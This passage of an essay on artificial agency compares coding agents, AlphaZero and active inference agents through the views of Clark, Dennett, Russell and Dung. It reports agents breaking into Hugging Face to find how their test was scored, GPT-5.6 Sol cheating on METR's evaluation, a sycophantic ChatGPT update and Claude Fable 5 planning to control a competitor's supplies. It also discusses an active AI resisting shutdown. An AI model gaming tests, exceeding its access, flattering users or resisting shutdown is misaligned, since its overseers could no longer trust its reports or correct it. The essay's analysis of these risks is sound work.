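The language-model agents of 2026 first learn from text that people wrote and developers selected. Many then practise on tasks, where they produce their own attempts and a program scores the results. *The Missing Reward* (2025) describes a proposal by the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton to move much further from fixed collections of human data towards experience that agents generate themselves, partly because good human data is running short. Even an agent that generates all of its own experience can still be learning from tests that a company wrote.

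These agents search folders, open files and run programs to see what fails. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how their test was scored. They were taking epistemic actions on other people's computers, in pursuit of a score that someone else had set.

| System | Objective | Source of training data | Acts to gain information | Can affect the outside world directly |
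|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier | Chosen by designers | Labelled by people | No | No |
| AlphaZero | Chosen by designers | Its own games | Within the game | No |
| Luo and colleagues' cooling controller | Chosen by designers | Old records at first, later its own trials | Yes, within limits | Cooling equipment only |
| Chatbot without tools | Chosen by developers | Mostly text by people, then scored answers | Only by asking the user | No, only through readers |
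| Coding agent of 2026 | Developers' training scores, then a user's request | Text by people, then its own attempts | Yes | Files, programs and sometimes networks |
| Active inference agent in a grid world | General rule, with preferences set or learned | Its own exploration | Yes | No |

By Clark's definition, the coding agent is still passive, because its developers and users chose what it should achieve. But like his active AI, it explores, sets itself subgoals and changes its surroundings. The grid-world agent has the architecture Clark worried about but can do nothing outside its simulation.

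### Russell's question

In Brooklyn, Stuart Russell asked Dennett about systems like the coding agent. He asked whether there was a middle ground between tools and conscious entities, made up of programs with explicit goals in the real world. Such programs could become as competent there as AlphaGo was at Go without being conscious. He also asked whether consciousness would gradually emerge as they became more competent, and how to avoid building it.

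According to Brockman's transcript, Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious in any interesting way. He cared more about whether a system can examine its own internal states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. He believed that humans are the only animals that can do this. He added that programs can work out causes and effects in a way that looks like conscious hypothesis testing, without any acquaintance with their own states.

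This answers the part of the question about competence and consciousness, but not the part about goals. Dennett's examples are programs that analyse causes, and a program that only does that is still a tool. Russell had asked about programs that act on goals. They fit neither of Dennett's categories, tools and colleagues, well, because they make decisions but cannot be held accountable for them.

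Clark would probably accept that the middle ground exists, since he also counts AlphaGo as passive. Unlike Dennett, he ties consciousness to having a body and acting in a world. He thinks a machine that sensed nothing like a heartbeat or hunger could perceive and act but would lack an important part of human consciousness. A language-model agent has no body of that kind, so Clark's account gives less reason to expect consciousness in it than Dennett's might if the agent became good at examining its own states.

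### Agency in several dimensions

Some philosophers describe agency without sorting systems into two or three categories. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) uses a profile of five features: how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect its surroundings, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it acts for reasons. A system can rank high on one feature and low on another. AlphaZero, for example, plans well but affects nothing beyond the board, whereas a thermostat, which can't plan, directly changes the temperature of a room.

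Unlike Chalmers, Dung separates autonomy from the power to affect the world. This makes it easier to say what changes when an owner connects a system to a bank account, because the system gains power while its planning and the origin of its goals stay the same. But a profile of such features does not give a single answer to whether one system is more of an agent than another, so a regulator who had to draw a line would still need to decide which features count most.

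Measurements from 2026 cover only parts of such a profile. METR's time horizon depends on planning and much else. Anthropic's figures on how often Claude Code users let the agent act without approval depend on users' trust as well as on the agent. Neither measures where the agent's goals come from.

METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. A model that finds and exploits hidden tests may be planning and acting very effectively, but it is not doing the task, so its competence is hard to measure without first knowing which objective it is pursuing.

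### Possible friends or enemies

Clark worried most about active AI because he thought such systems could become "genuine enemies" if their "blunt general imperative" played out in the wrong environment, though they could also become friends. He also said he would greatly like to see powerful ones built, because they would explore new kinds of mind.

All the actual harm in the earlier sections, from the sycophantic ChatGPT update to the break-in at Hugging Face, came from systems that he would call passive or from simpler automation, so a system can cause harm without a general imperative of its own.

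This record does not refute Clark, because active inference agents have had few chances to do harm. Researchers have mostly run them in small simulations, while hundreds of millions of people use language models. A fair comparison would need active systems with abilities and access to the world similar to those of language models, and none existed in 2026.

An active system would probably be harder to control than a passive one of the same ability. Engineers can check a passive system's objective for omissions, but they can learn much less from an active system's general imperative, because the system's specific goals depend on what it encounters. A machine that behaves well in a laboratory might form different goals in a city. The general imperative could also be a bad proxy for what people want. For example, a version of the living-room device that minimised prediction errors might lock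 the doors at nine because this makes the family easier to predict.

An active AI that had to keep itself going would have something to lose, so it might be able to make the credible promises that Dennett thought robots could not make. That would bring it closer to being the artificial colleague he did not want. It would also have a direct reason to resist being switched off, whereas a vending agent would resist only if staying on earned it more money.

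But a system can be dangerous without choosing its own ultimate goal, because a harmful plan affects people in much the same way whether it comes from the owner's objective or the system's own. Claude Fable 5 was instructed to make money and planned to control a competitor's supplies, a subgoal that nobody had written. Clark expected unplanned subgoals from active AI, but by 2026 passive systems were already producing them.

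Pezzulo and colleagues suggested in 2026 that robots which learned among people from the start might come to share human values more naturally, making friendship more likely. Nobody has tested this on a capable system. People learn their values this way, and most, though not all, get on with their neighbours.
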